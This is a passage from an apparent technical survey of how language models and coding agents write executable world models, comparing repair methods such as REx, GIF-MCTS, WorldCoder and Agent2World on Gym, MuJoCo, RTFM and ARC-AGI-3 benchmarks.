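Tang and colleagues published the rule as a general method for repairing code, called REx (short for "Refine, Explore, Exploit"). It takes about ten lines of Python to implement. They tested it on competition programming, visual puzzles, and a problem from software verification. They compared it with always repairing the best program, with breadth-first search, and with repairing a fixed number of first drafts in turn. REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls to the language model, but it solved only modestly more problems in the end, and it did not reduce the number of calls on the easiest programming problems.

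REx also keeps an empty program among its candidates, and "repairing" that one means starting over. Dainese and colleagues found GIF-MCTS at least as accurate as WorldCoder. They attribute the advantage to GIF-MCTS's more varied programs, because their version of WorldCoder wrote only one program from scratch and then kept repairing. The result supports fresh starts, which REx can also make, but it gives little evidence that a tree of partial programs is better than a random draw.

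Both methods rely on the share of passed tests, which is a crude measure of how close a program is to being right. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, note that two programs with the same pass rate may need very different amounts of work, because one may have a single local error and the other several that interact. Their system, CodeTriage, has the language model propose several edits in words. A second model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, then reads the test output, the diagnosis and each proposed edit, and predicts how many more repairs that route would take. CodeTriage turns only the most promising edit into a program.

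On 5,001 recorded repair trees for competition programming problems, CodeTriage needed 11.5 attempts on average to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best rule based on pass rates and 16.5 for random choice. Reading the failures therefore helped more than using the pass rate did. But the advantage shrank when Sharony and colleagues used CodeTriage with 11 language models it had not been trained on. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 84.8% of the problems, compared with 83.8% for REx. None of these problems involved writing a world model, but I see no reason to expect a much larger effect for world models.

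### When a plain conversation is enough

The simplest way to organise repairs is without search. In what Lehrach and colleagues call *conversation*, the language model writes a draft, the script returns the stack trace of a failed test (the error message and the chain of function calls that led to it), and the model writes a new version, all in one growing chat. In their *tree search*, which follows REx, each call starts from a fresh prompt that contains only the chosen program, the instructions, and failed tests for that program.

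They compared the two on five games without hidden information, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time. They had invented two of the games themselves, so the model could not have seen code for them. Both methods produced programs that passed every training test in all five games.

| Game | Calls, conversation | Calls, tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Connect four | 3.2 | 2.0 |
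| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Backgammon | 13.2 | 16.8 |

Conversation is enough for games like the five on which Lehrach and colleagues compared it with tree search. They write that tree search has a slight advantage in accuracy and number of calls, but their figures do not support this. Conversation needed fewer calls in two games, more in one, and the same number in the other two. On new transitions, the two methods were equally accurate in four games, and conversation was ahead by about 0.0001 in backgammon.

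Card games with hidden information were harder. With tree search, Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, took 4.4 calls on average, but an invented card game called Hand of war took 144, and gin rummy used all 500 allowed calls without producing a perfect program. Lehrach and colleagues chose tree search for these games because it can backtrack, which is a reasonable argument. But they did not run conversations on the same games, so we don't know how much the backtracking helped.

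In a conversation, the model can see its failed repairs and avoid repeating them. But this history makes every call longer and may lead the model to keep a wrong idea from its first draft. These drawbacks hardly matter if the draft needs only a few corrections. Tree search can return to an older version or start over, so it looks more useful with a weaker model, or when the rules are so intricate that repairing one often breaks another. A practical compromise is to begin with a conversation and start a new one from scratch if the pass rate stops rising.

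### Coding agents

A coding agent can do everything in the loop itself. It writes the program to a file, runs it, reads the error messages, writes more tests and decides what to change next, so no outside algorithm has to choose between *generate*, *improve* and *fix*.

*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) was early to apply this to world models. One agent searches the web for details missing from the description, and a second writes the program and debugs it by running it. A third then writes unit tests based on the description, and a fourth plays in the simulated environment to look for problems such as unreachable goals. This testing requires no recorded play and responds to the mistakes in a particular program, whereas GIF-MCTS uses the same ten trajectories throughout. But a testing agent that misreads the description in the same way as the programming agent will approve the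 mistake, which a recording of the real environment would expose.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to compare several methods of translating 103 descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. A single agent with tools produced a valid file for 79% of the descriptions, and the full team of agents did so for 93%. Direct generation without feedback succeeded on 46%, and GIF-MCTS on 45%. GIF-MCTS was built around recorded trajectories, whereas this benchmark pairs descriptions with reference files, so the low score counts less against it. The gap between direct generation and the single agent shows how much a model gains from running its own code and looking things up.

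Repair sessions that ended in a program the testers approved also made useful training data. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on 1,526 such sessions, and its scores across their benchmarks rose by an average of 31%. The systems of 2024 left the language model unchanged and improved only the procedure around it.

A more recent system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has no description to start from and has to find out the rules by playing. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gives OpenAI's coding agent Codex a folder with three nearly empty Python files, one for the transition function, one for converting between screen images and states, and one for the planner. A simple controller starts the game, passes on the observations and sends standard prompts,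 but contains no knowledge about any game.

The folder also contains programs for checking the work. The main one replays every recorded attempt through the agent's world model. In a later version of the system, described in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), the world model must exactly reproduce all 64 × 64 cells of the settled picture after each move, and whether the level is still running, won or lost. In a second check, the planner must find a winning sequence inside the world model for each level the agent has already completed. In the first version, the prompts also include an instruction to carry out plans through a program that compares each prediction with the real screen and stops at the first difference, so every move in the real game also tests the world model.

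The controller also repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. GIF-MCTS and REx have no equivalent step and accept any program that passes, even one full of exceptions for individual transitions. Such a program is less likely to be correct on unseen states.

To find out which of these parts matter, Rodionov compared four versions of the agent on the 25 public games, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The first version only had to keep written notes about the rules. The second also had to maintain a world model as code, the third added the requests to simplify, and the fourth added the fixed file structure and the replay checks. All four could run Python at any time.

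The version with checks scored highest in all four settings, beating the next best version by 0.6 to 6.8 points out of 100, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as the version with notes. Maintaining a program without the checks was worse than keeping notes in three of the four settings. A stronger model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agents with notes and with checks both completed every level. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise, and the newer models may have seen the public games in training.

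These agents still depend on recorded transitions, an exact comparison and specific feedback about failures. They no longer need the methods for allocating repairs, such as the two-line blocks, the temporary values and the Beta distributions. Each agent revises a single set of files in one long session, which makes this approach a later form of the plain conversation.

It also has that method's main weakness. In one of Rodionov's games, the version with checks scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at the higher effort setting, after apparently fixating on a wrong idea, although it scored between 48 and 100 on the same game in the other three settings. In a run that he later discarded for technical reasons, the agent used 1,008 moves on the first level of a game, where the human baseline is 61. Thompson sampling is designed to prevent this kind of persistence, because each failure makes another attempt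 on the same program less likely. Rodionov instead added a prompt. If the agent loses a level after more than 50 further moves on it, the controller tells it to look for overlooked evidence, form a new hypothesis and plan differently. The average score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0, but the new version also had a faster game client, so the prompt may not explain the whole gain.

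## How well do these programs predict and plan in Gym environments?

The main test of world models written as code in Gym is the Code World Models Benchmark, which Dainese and colleagues published in 2024 together with GIF-MCTS. The best programs that year were close to perfect in environments with a few discrete actions but mostly failed on simulated robots. The few later results show little progress on the robots when the method stays the same.

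### The benchmark

The benchmark has 18 environments from Gymnasium. Six have discrete actions: CliffWalking, Taxi (deliver a passenger on a grid), Blackjack, CartPole, MountainCar (rock a weak car back and forth to get it up a hill) and Acrobot (swing up a two-link pendulum). The other 12 have continuous actions. Pendulum follows a short equation, and the remaining 11 run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies and their contact with the ground. These 11 range from a cart that balances a pole to a humanoid with 17 actuators, whose observation is a list of 376 numbers.

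The language model gets documentation that ranges from 47 lines for CliffWalking to 204 for the humanoid. Dainese and colleagues removed links that could lead to the source code. The CartPole text, for example, explains the four observed numbers, the two actions, the reward and the conditions that end an episode, but doesn't give the cart's mass or the strength of a push.

Each environment has about ten recorded trajectories, which together contain at most about 1,000 transitions. The accuracy scores come from the same transitions that guided the repairs, so they measure how well a program fits its training data and may overstate its accuracy on new states.

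Dainese and colleagues also let a planner use each program and compared the results with two reference points. The normalised return is

R = (R_program − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

R_program is the average total reward when the planner searches inside the written program, R_true is the average when it searches inside the true environment, and R_random is the average for random actions. In Pendulum, random actions scored −1,122.8, planning with GPT-4 Turbo's program scored −739.8, and planning with the true environment scored −373.6. Planning with the program therefore gained 383.0 of the 749.2 points between random actions and planning with the true environment, a normalised return of 0.51.

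The planners were deliberately simple. For discrete actions, MCTS ran 25 trials per move, with random playouts of up to 100 moves. For continuous actions, the cross-entropy method ran 20 rounds of 1,000 candidate sequences and chose up to 100 actions at a time. Each return is an average over ten episodes.

### Results from 2024

| Model and method | Accuracy, discrete | Return, discrete | Accuracy, continuous | Return, continuous |
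|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The Llama 3 figures are averages over three runs, while the GPT-4 Turbo figures come from a single run. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a runnable program for each of the 18 environments, but Llama 3 never did so for either of the two humanoid environments.

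The averages hide large differences between environments. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo with GIF-MCTS:

| Environment | Accuracy | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CliffWalking | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MountainCar | 1.00 | undefined |
| Taxi | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Blackjack | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Acrobot | 0.53 | undefined |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Humanoid | 0.43 | 0.01 |
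| HumanoidStandup | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Reacher | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Pusher | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Pendulum | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Hopper | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Swimmer | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The programs predicted four of the six discrete environments almost perfectly. Blackjack deals its cards at random, so no deterministic program can reproduce every recorded hand. Acrobot was the only clear failure. The average return excludes Acrobot and MountainCar because planning with the true environment scored no better than random play in either, so the formula would divide by zero. The discrete return of 0.81 is therefore an average over the other four environments, where accuracy averaged 0.98, compared with 0.91 across all six.

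The accuracy scores for the continuous environments overstate how well the programs predict. In environments such as HalfCheetah and Swimmer, the done flag is almost always False, so a program can score 0.33 without predicting any next state or reward correctly. InvertedPendulum gives a reward of 1 at every step, so a program can score about 0.66 there while getting every next state wrong. The average return of 0.26 comes almost entirely from Reacher, Pusher, Ant and Pendulum. The other eight environments average 0.04, which is close to random play.

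Dainese and colleagues also compared the programs with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that trains a neural network to act from recorded data alone. CQL learned from the same ten or so trajectories. It scored higher than planning with GPT-4 Turbo's programs in ten of the 12 continuous environments, often by a wide margin, such as 278 against 11.5 in Walker2d and 137.4 against 23.3 in Hopper. Planning with the programs scored clearly higher in Pendulum and very slightly higher in Reacher.

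For the discrete environments, Dainese and colleagues conclude that the programs "compare favourably", but the evidence is thin. GPT-4 Turbo's programs did better than CQL in Taxi and Blackjack, CQL did better in Acrobot and slightly better in CartPole, the two tied in MountainCar, and the CQL run for CliffWalking failed. CQL was also at a disadvantage, because researchers normally train it on about a million transitions per task. Here it had far fewer and started to overfit almost immediately.

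The raw rewards match the normalised returns in the continuous environments, but not in all the discrete ones. In CartPole, random play scored 24.4, planning with GPT-4 Turbo's program scored 310.4, and planning with the true environment scored 494. These scores give a normalised return of 0.61, but the reported return is 0.99. The raw Taxi scores give 0.58 rather than the reported 0.87, and in Blackjack the program's raw score was slightly worse than random play. The raw and normalised figures may come from different episodes. With only ten episodes per environment, chance could account for much of the difference, particularly in Blackjack, where a player wins or loses at most one point per hand. The normalised return of 0.81 for the discrete environments is therefore best treated as approximate.

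### Why the return lags behind the accuracy

Dainese and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because programs often mispredict how episodes end. Endings, especially successful ones, are rare in the recorded play, so getting them wrong lowers accuracy only slightly. But these errors can hurt planning because the reward often comes at the end.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 recorded transitions reach the goal. A program predicts every next state correctly, but it treats the goal like any other square and never predicts the end of the episode or the reward for it. It gets full marks on 990 transitions and a third of a point on each of the other ten:

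A = (990 + 10 × ⅓) / 1,000 = 0.993

On the door grid from the first section, the same mistake would make every sequence of four moves worth −4, so the planner would rank the route through the door no higher than four pushes against a wall. If the recorded play never reached the goal, this program would score a perfect 1.000, and the repair loop would have nothing to correct.

Small prediction errors can greatly affect return. In Taxi, the programs GPT-4 Turbo wrote with GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder both had an accuracy of 0.99, but their returns were 0.87 and 0.67. In the discrete environments, removing *fix* from GIF-MCTS lowered Llama 3's accuracy by only 0.07 but its return by 0.28.

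The gap may also come from situations that the recorded play didn't cover, since a planner can search well beyond that play. Dainese and colleagues mention this as a second possible cause, but they did not measure how much it contributed. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) is devoted to this problem.

They also write that accuracy is always higher than return unless the program is flawless, which is true of their averages but not of every environment. In Reacher, Pusher, Ant and Pendulum, GPT-4 Turbo's programs had higher returns than accuracies. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to touch a target. The accuracy score counts a slightly wrong prediction of the next state the same as a very wrong one, but a rough idea of which way the arm will swing is probably enough to choose a good action.

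On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, planning with GPT-4 Turbo's program scored 897 points, compared with −33 for random play and 1,305 for planning with the true simulator. Yet the program, which Dainese and colleagues print, is useless as a model of Ant's physics. It predicts the next state by adding random noise to the current one, and the action affects only the reward, as a penalty for using force. A planner that trusts this program will therefore use as little force as possible. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ant gives a reward for every step that the robot stays "alive", so a controller can score well while hardly moving. Standing still would explain how planning with this program scored so far above random play.

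In MountainCar, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo's program was perfect, but the planner still scored −200, the same as random play. It got the same result when it planned with the true environment. A car that moves at random rarely gets up the hill, and 25 trials per move were too few to find a way up.

### A game in which only a perfect program was enough

Dainese and colleagues also ran a test on Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), a grid game from 2020 in which the player has to read a manual that lists each monster's team and the items that defeat it. The goal is to defeat a monster from a given team. This takes several steps of reasoning, because the player has to work out which monster belongs to that team, what it is weak to, and which item on the board exploits that weakness. Dainese and colleagues simplified the game by using the same manual in every episode and stopping the monsters from moving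 at random.

| Model and method | Calls | Accuracy | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder | 50 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 10 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder | 50 | 0.64 | −0.06 |

The return reached 1.00 only when the accuracy did. When accuracy was below 1.00, improving it didn't reliably raise the return. With WorldCoder, 40 more calls nearly doubled the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo's program, but the return fell. The margins of error are wide enough for that drop to be chance.

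Dainese and colleagues print an RTFM program written by Llama 3. Its `step()` function moves the player around the board but never changes what the player is carrying. Picking up an item has no effect, so a planner cannot find a way to win when the player starts empty-handed. The program can still predict many moves correctly, because most moves in the game don't involve picking anything up.

A good description can make up for missing examples. Dainese and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten trajectories that all ended in defeat and so contained no positive reward. GPT-4 Turbo, again with 50 calls, wrote a program that was correct on all ten and also on the original set, which included victories. The manual it was given stated how to win. This was one run on one game, but it suggests that a description can cover the rare endings that recorded play tends to leave out.

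### Could the models have remembered Gym's source code?

Gym's source code is public and very likely in language models' training data. A model asked to write CartPole might reproduce the original program instead of working one out from the documentation. A high score would then be little evidence of how well the model can write programs for environments outside its training data.

There is good evidence that this happened at least in part in CartPole. GPT-4 Turbo's program uses a gravity of 9.8, a cart mass of 1.0, a pole mass of 0.1, a force of 10 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. None of these numbers is in the description. They can't have come from the recorded play, because GPT-4 Turbo reached its best programs for the discrete environments with *generate* requests alone, and these contain no transitions. The program also sets the pole's length to 0.5 with the comment "actually half the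 pole's length", and the same comment is in Gym's file.

Dainese and colleagues acknowledge that constants in CartPole resemble public code, but they give several reasons to think that memory doesn't explain their results:

- The logic of the written `step()` functions differs from the originals.
- The official MuJoCo environments call the physics engine, which the written programs could not use, so the code had to be different.
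- The simplified version of RTFM had never been published.
- The methods they compared used the same language models, so any remembered code would have helped all of them.

The first reason is weak for CartPole, since the equations and most of the constants are the same and only the arrangement differs. The second applies to the environments where the programs mostly failed, so it can't show that the programs that succeeded did so without relying on memory. RTFM is the best evidence, because GPT-4 Turbo reached a perfect score on a version it could not have copied. But the original game was public, and the new version only removes some of its variation. The fourth reason supports the comparison between GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder, but not the absolute scores.

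There is also some evidence against simple recall. GPT-4 Turbo had probably seen the source code for Acrobot and Pendulum, which are short programs in the same public library as CartPole, but it scored only 0.53 and 0.38 on them. A more direct test would be to change CartPole's constants, state the new values in the description, and check whether the model uses them or the familiar ones.

Later studies have taken more precautions. When Hu and colleagues gave their agents web search, they blocked the benchmark's source code and the Gym repository. This stops an agent from looking up the answer but cannot remove what the model learned in training. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) wrote a Python version of a Pokémon card game as a control, kept it out of public repositories, and had a coding agent translate it into a faster form.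 The translation matched the original over 100 test episodes. Because the agent could read the code it was translating, this result rules out memory as the explanation for success at translation, but not for success at writing a world model from a description.

### What newer models have achieved

In 2025, Hu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini, comparing older methods with their own team of agents, Agent2World.

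| Method with GPT-4.1 mini | Accuracy, discrete | Return, discrete | Accuracy, continuous | Return, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft, no feedback | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| WorldCoder | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One agent with tools | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Agent2World, full team | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

A small model from 2025 thus did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. Agent2World's accuracy in the discrete environments is more convincing than the older scores because the system doesn't use the recorded trajectories to repair its programs. For the robots, accuracy is still close to 0.33, the score a program can get by predicting only the done flag correctly.

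The results again show that return can be higher without a matching gain in accuracy. Agent2World and GIF-MCTS were almost equally accurate in the discrete environments, but Agent2World's return was 0.15 higher. When Hu and colleagues gave GIF-MCTS the web-searching agent's notes, its accuracy fell slightly, to 0.89, while its return rose to 0.80. They attribute Agent2World's advantage to its tests. Removing the agent that writes unit tests lowered accuracy by 0.30 and return by 0.45 in the discrete environments. Removing the agent that tries out the simulated environment lowered return by 0.26. These are averages over very few environments, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little.

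Hu and colleagues also examined the mistakes by hand. Early drafts mostly had superficial faults, such as functions with the wrong arguments or states in the wrong format. Repairs removed these, so a growing share of the remaining errors were in the dynamics. This fits the scores, which better testing improved most in environments whose rules the model could write correctly once testing revealed the error.

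The most informative recent result comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who in September 2026 published a test of the original GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder code with Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo, on ten of the benchmark's MuJoCo environments. Each method had 30 calls per environment and no access to the physics engine. The table compares the total rewards for GIF-MCTS in this test with those from the earlier runs. The last column shows Ahmed and colleagues' own method, which uses no world model or planner. The language model writes a controller that chooses actions directly, and a numerical search in the real environment then tunes the controller's parameters.

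| Environment | Random play | GPT-4 Turbo's program | Claude Opus 4.8's program | True simulator | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32 | 23 | 57 | 229 | 1,155 |
| HalfCheetah | −305 | −23 | −87 | 893 | 3,959 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 12 | 32 | 335 | 1,389 |
| Swimmer | −6 | 8 | −11 | 318 | 321 |
| Humanoid | 139 | 162 | 154 | 1,861 | 473 |
| Ant | −33 | 897 | 448 | 1,305 | 1,004 |
| HumanoidStandup | 33,240 | 29,406 | 29,715 | 138,076 | 127,370 |
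| InvertedPendulum | 8 | 11 | 5 | 43 | 1,000 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 49 | 53 | 84 | 242 | 9,359 |
| Reacher | −43.7 | −11.2 | −7.0 | −6.8 | −9.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8's programs did better than GPT-4 Turbo's in five environments and worse in the other five. The average return over all ten, normalised with the random and true-simulator scores from 2024, is 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-4 Turbo. Two years of progress in language models made no visible difference to these results, even though Claude Opus 4.8 had 30 calls and GPT-4 Turbo had 10.

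Claude Opus 4.8 may still be better at writing physics code. Ahmed and colleagues report returns for these programs, not accuracies, so the programs may have improved in ways that this planner could not use. They also had no reason to adapt the 2024 prompts and search settings to a newer model, since GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder were the methods they were competing against. A coding agent that could run its own experiments might well do better.

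The planner was a large part of the problem. In six of the ten environments, Ahmed and colleagues' controllers scored higher than planning with the true simulator. In InvertedPendulum, a controller reached 1,000 points, while the planner reached 43 with perfect predictions, so a normalised return of 1 would still be a very poor result there. The controllers' scores can also be misleading, because some environments give a reward for staying alive. The Humanoid controller scored 473 points while moving slightly backwards. HalfCheetah has no such reward, however, and its controller ran 213 metres.

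No study appears to have reported the accuracy or return of a 2026 frontier model's programs on the complete benchmark. The closest work with a newer model, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), tested controllers written by a coding agent with GPT-6 Astra. The agent was given each environment's source code, which served as the world model, so it didn't have to write one. It succeeded in every episode of four small grid games. In LunarLander, a Gym environment in which a spacecraft has to land, it reached the target score after about 20,000 steps of practice, compared with 2.1 million for a standard reinforcement learning method.

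The agent did less well on walking and running robots. Using only recorded data, it averaged 59.9 on nine MuJoCo tasks, compared with 80.6 for CQL, which here had as much data as it was designed for. Even a model with access to an exact description of the physics doesn't necessarily find good movements.

Karten and colleagues' work suggests that language models can write the physics under better conditions. Their coding agent, using the small model Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote HalfCheetah from MuJoCo's source code for $3.26. Over 100 episodes, each step of the new version agreed with the original to within 0.001. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.33 in the same environment, working from the documentation. Besides the source code, the agent needed separate tests for each part of the physics, such as whether the mass matrix was symmetric. With these tests, it succeeded after five rounds of repair. When it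 could only compare whole episodes, it had still not succeeded after 42 rounds, because it couldn't tell which part had caused an error. GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder also had only recorded transitions to go by, so vague feedback may partly explain why they failed on the robots.

A program can be useful for pretraining even if it isn't accurate enough to plan with. *ProDVI* (2026) uses programs to generate artificial transitions, pretrains part of a neural network on them, and then trains the network in the real environment. Errors in the program can still slow learning, but the agent no longer depends on the program when it acts.

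## Can the program be learned by acting, when nobody explains the rules?

An agent in an unfamiliar game has neither the written description nor the finished set of recordings that the language model had in the Gym experiments. It has to make its own recordings by acting, and at first many programs fit them. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle game with the code name tu93. A bar of 64 cells shows what share of a fixed budget of moves the player has left, but the screen never shows the budget itself. After one move, the bar is 63 cells long. The game rounds the bar to whole cells, so any budget from 43 to 127 moves fits, which leaves 85 programs that differ only in that number. If the bar is 61 cells long after the second move, only the nine budgets from 43 to 51 remain.

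The size of the move budget matters to a planner, because a 60-move route works with a budget of 127 but not with 51. But the agent can only narrow the range of possible budgets by using moves, which it can't get back. So it needs a way to choose among the programs that fit its observations and to decide which experiments are worth the moves they use.

### Optimism as a reason to explore

WorldCoder, whose repair method an earlier section described, favours programs in which a planner can find a reward. Tang and colleagues give the agent a goal in words, such as "open the door", but no rules. After ten random moves, GPT-4 writes a transition function T̂ and a reward function R̂, which returns the reward and whether the episode has ended. Together they must fit every recorded transition (s, a, r, s′, d):

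T̂(s, a) = s′ and R̂(s, a, s′) = (r, d)

They must also be optimistic. Inside the program, some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ has to lead from the starting state s₀ to a positive reward that ends the episode:

sᵢ = T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for i = 1, …, n, and R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) = (r, True) with r > 0

If no such sequence exists, GPT-4 has to revise the program, even if the program agrees with everything the agent has seen. REx picks which program to revise. Optimism counts towards a program's score only once the program fits all the data.

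The door grid from the first section shows why this makes an agent explore. Suppose the walker has wandered around the two left columns without touching the key or the door. It now stands just left of the door, and its goal is to reach the square on the other side. At least three programs fit its experience.

| Rule for the door | Best plan inside the program |
|---|---|
| The door is a wall | None |
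| Anyone can walk through | Right, right |
| A walker with the key can walk through | Up, down, right, right |

An agent that only had to fit its observations could keep the first rule forever and would find the key only by luck. The optimism condition excludes that rule because it gives no route to the goal. Suppose GPT-4 proposes the second rule. The planner picks "right, right", but the first move leaves the walker where it was, which contradicts the program. The first rule fits this new observation too, but it still gives no route to the goal. The third rule fits and gives a route, and its plan works. The agent has used five moves, including the failed one that revealed the door was locked.

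Optimism requires only that some route to the goal exist, so a rule that the door opens on the tenth push would also satisfy it. The idea of fetching the key comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge of keys and doors.

Every optimistic plan either reaches the goal or produces an observation that refutes the program. Tang and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the number of actions the agent needs:

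D × (K + 1)

D is the number of actions on the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of possible observations in which none follows from the others. With D = 30 and K = 10, the agent would need at most 330 actions. The theorem assumes a world without chance, a perfect planner, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both conditions. The bound is useless for Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, which makes D infinite.

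The proof also wrongly assumes that a new surprise never makes an older one redundant. For example, suppose there are 100 buttons, and every candidate program says that the buttons up to some number are dead and all later ones win. If button 7 is dead, then buttons 1 to 6 are too, so K is only 2. But an agent that tries the buttons in order may need 100 presses. The argument works if K instead counts the longest possible series of surprises, but that number can be much larger.

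### What WorldCoder learned in grid worlds

In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a usable world model from its first 50 actions, with $15 in language-model costs. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning needed more than a million actions to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data certainly included text about Sokoban, but ReAct, which has the language model reason about each move and then choose it directly, solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned an unfamiliar rule when pairs of teleporters were added that stop working if a box blocks them. It still failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attributed to the planner.

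Optimism made little difference in Sokoban, because the game gives a reward for every box on a target and random moves earn some of these rewards. It made a large difference in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the reward usually comes only at the end. In one task, where the agent has to pick up a box behind a locked door, WorldCoder learned the rules from scratch in no more than 100 actions. It failed without the optimism condition, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, still failed after 300 million actions.

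In that run, random moves taught the agent only how to turn. GPT-4 then guessed how walking works, and the agent walked into the locked door. It next tried to pick up the key by stepping onto it, which the game doesn't allow, and learned to pick it up from the neighbouring square. After opening the door, it tried to take the box while still holding the key. GPT-4 corrected its untested guess about how to drop things, and the next plan succeeded.

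Tang and colleagues also had the agent reuse its program across a sequence of five MiniGrid tasks. When the agent moved from an empty room to one with a key and a door, it had to experiment again because its program had no rules for those objects. The next task, "open the door", had the same objects but a new goal, so GPT-4 only had to write a new reward function. The agent could then follow the instruction without exploring further. It used optimism to check GPT-4's work, sending the reward function back for repair if it made the goal unreachable. A version that used GPT-4's reward function without this check often failed.

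The largest test was AlfWorld, a simulated household in which a robot heats, cools and moves objects. The program grew to more than 250 lines. The agent typically solved a task in its first episode, after around 20 exploratory steps. Without optimism, it never earned any reward. Tang and colleagues also helped the agent by giving it partial credit for states whose description shared words with the goal.

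In all three environments, the named objects in WorldCoder's states revealed a good part of the rules, such as that a "Door" can be "locked". The agent was also given its goal.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

The turn-based games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) remove both kinds of help. They come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for AI systems. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The possible actions are up to five keys, an undo key, and a click on any cell. Nothing explains what these actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

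The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. Their results also provide the yardstick for the score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If the middle-ranked person who completed level l used h_l actions and the agent used a_l, the score for the level is

z_l = min( (h_l / a_l)², 1.15 )

An unfinished level scores zero. Level l has weight l, so later levels count for more, and the score for a game is

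100 × min( Σ l·z_l , Σ l over completed levels ) / Σ l over all levels

The overall score is the average over all games. (The foundation's paper prints the formula with the cap inside the square. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, recomputed the official scorecards and found that the cap applies after squaring, as above.)

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes the first four levels as efficiently as the human baseline scores 100 × 10/21 = 47.6. If it takes twice as many actions, it gets a quarter of the score on each level, and its total drops to 11.9. Thinking, writing code and running simulations don't count as actions, but restarting a level does. This makes a world model attractive, because an agent can test a plan in it without using any actions.

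In March 2026, the best models from four leading companies scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on 55 unpublished games, with a three-line prompt and no tools. Another 25 games are public and deliberately easier. The foundation keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because developers can study those games while building their systems. In one of its tests, a set of tools built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

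### Rodionov's agent and exact replay

Rodionov's system from May 2026 showed how far a coding agent could get on the public games by writing a world model. After each change to its program, the agent has to check it by exact replay. For a recorded attempt with screens o₀, …, oₙ and actions a₁, …, aₙ, the check is

s₀ = init(o₀), sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ), and render(sₜ) = oₜ for every t

The function `init` reads the starting state from the first screen, f is the transition function, and `render` draws the screen for a state.

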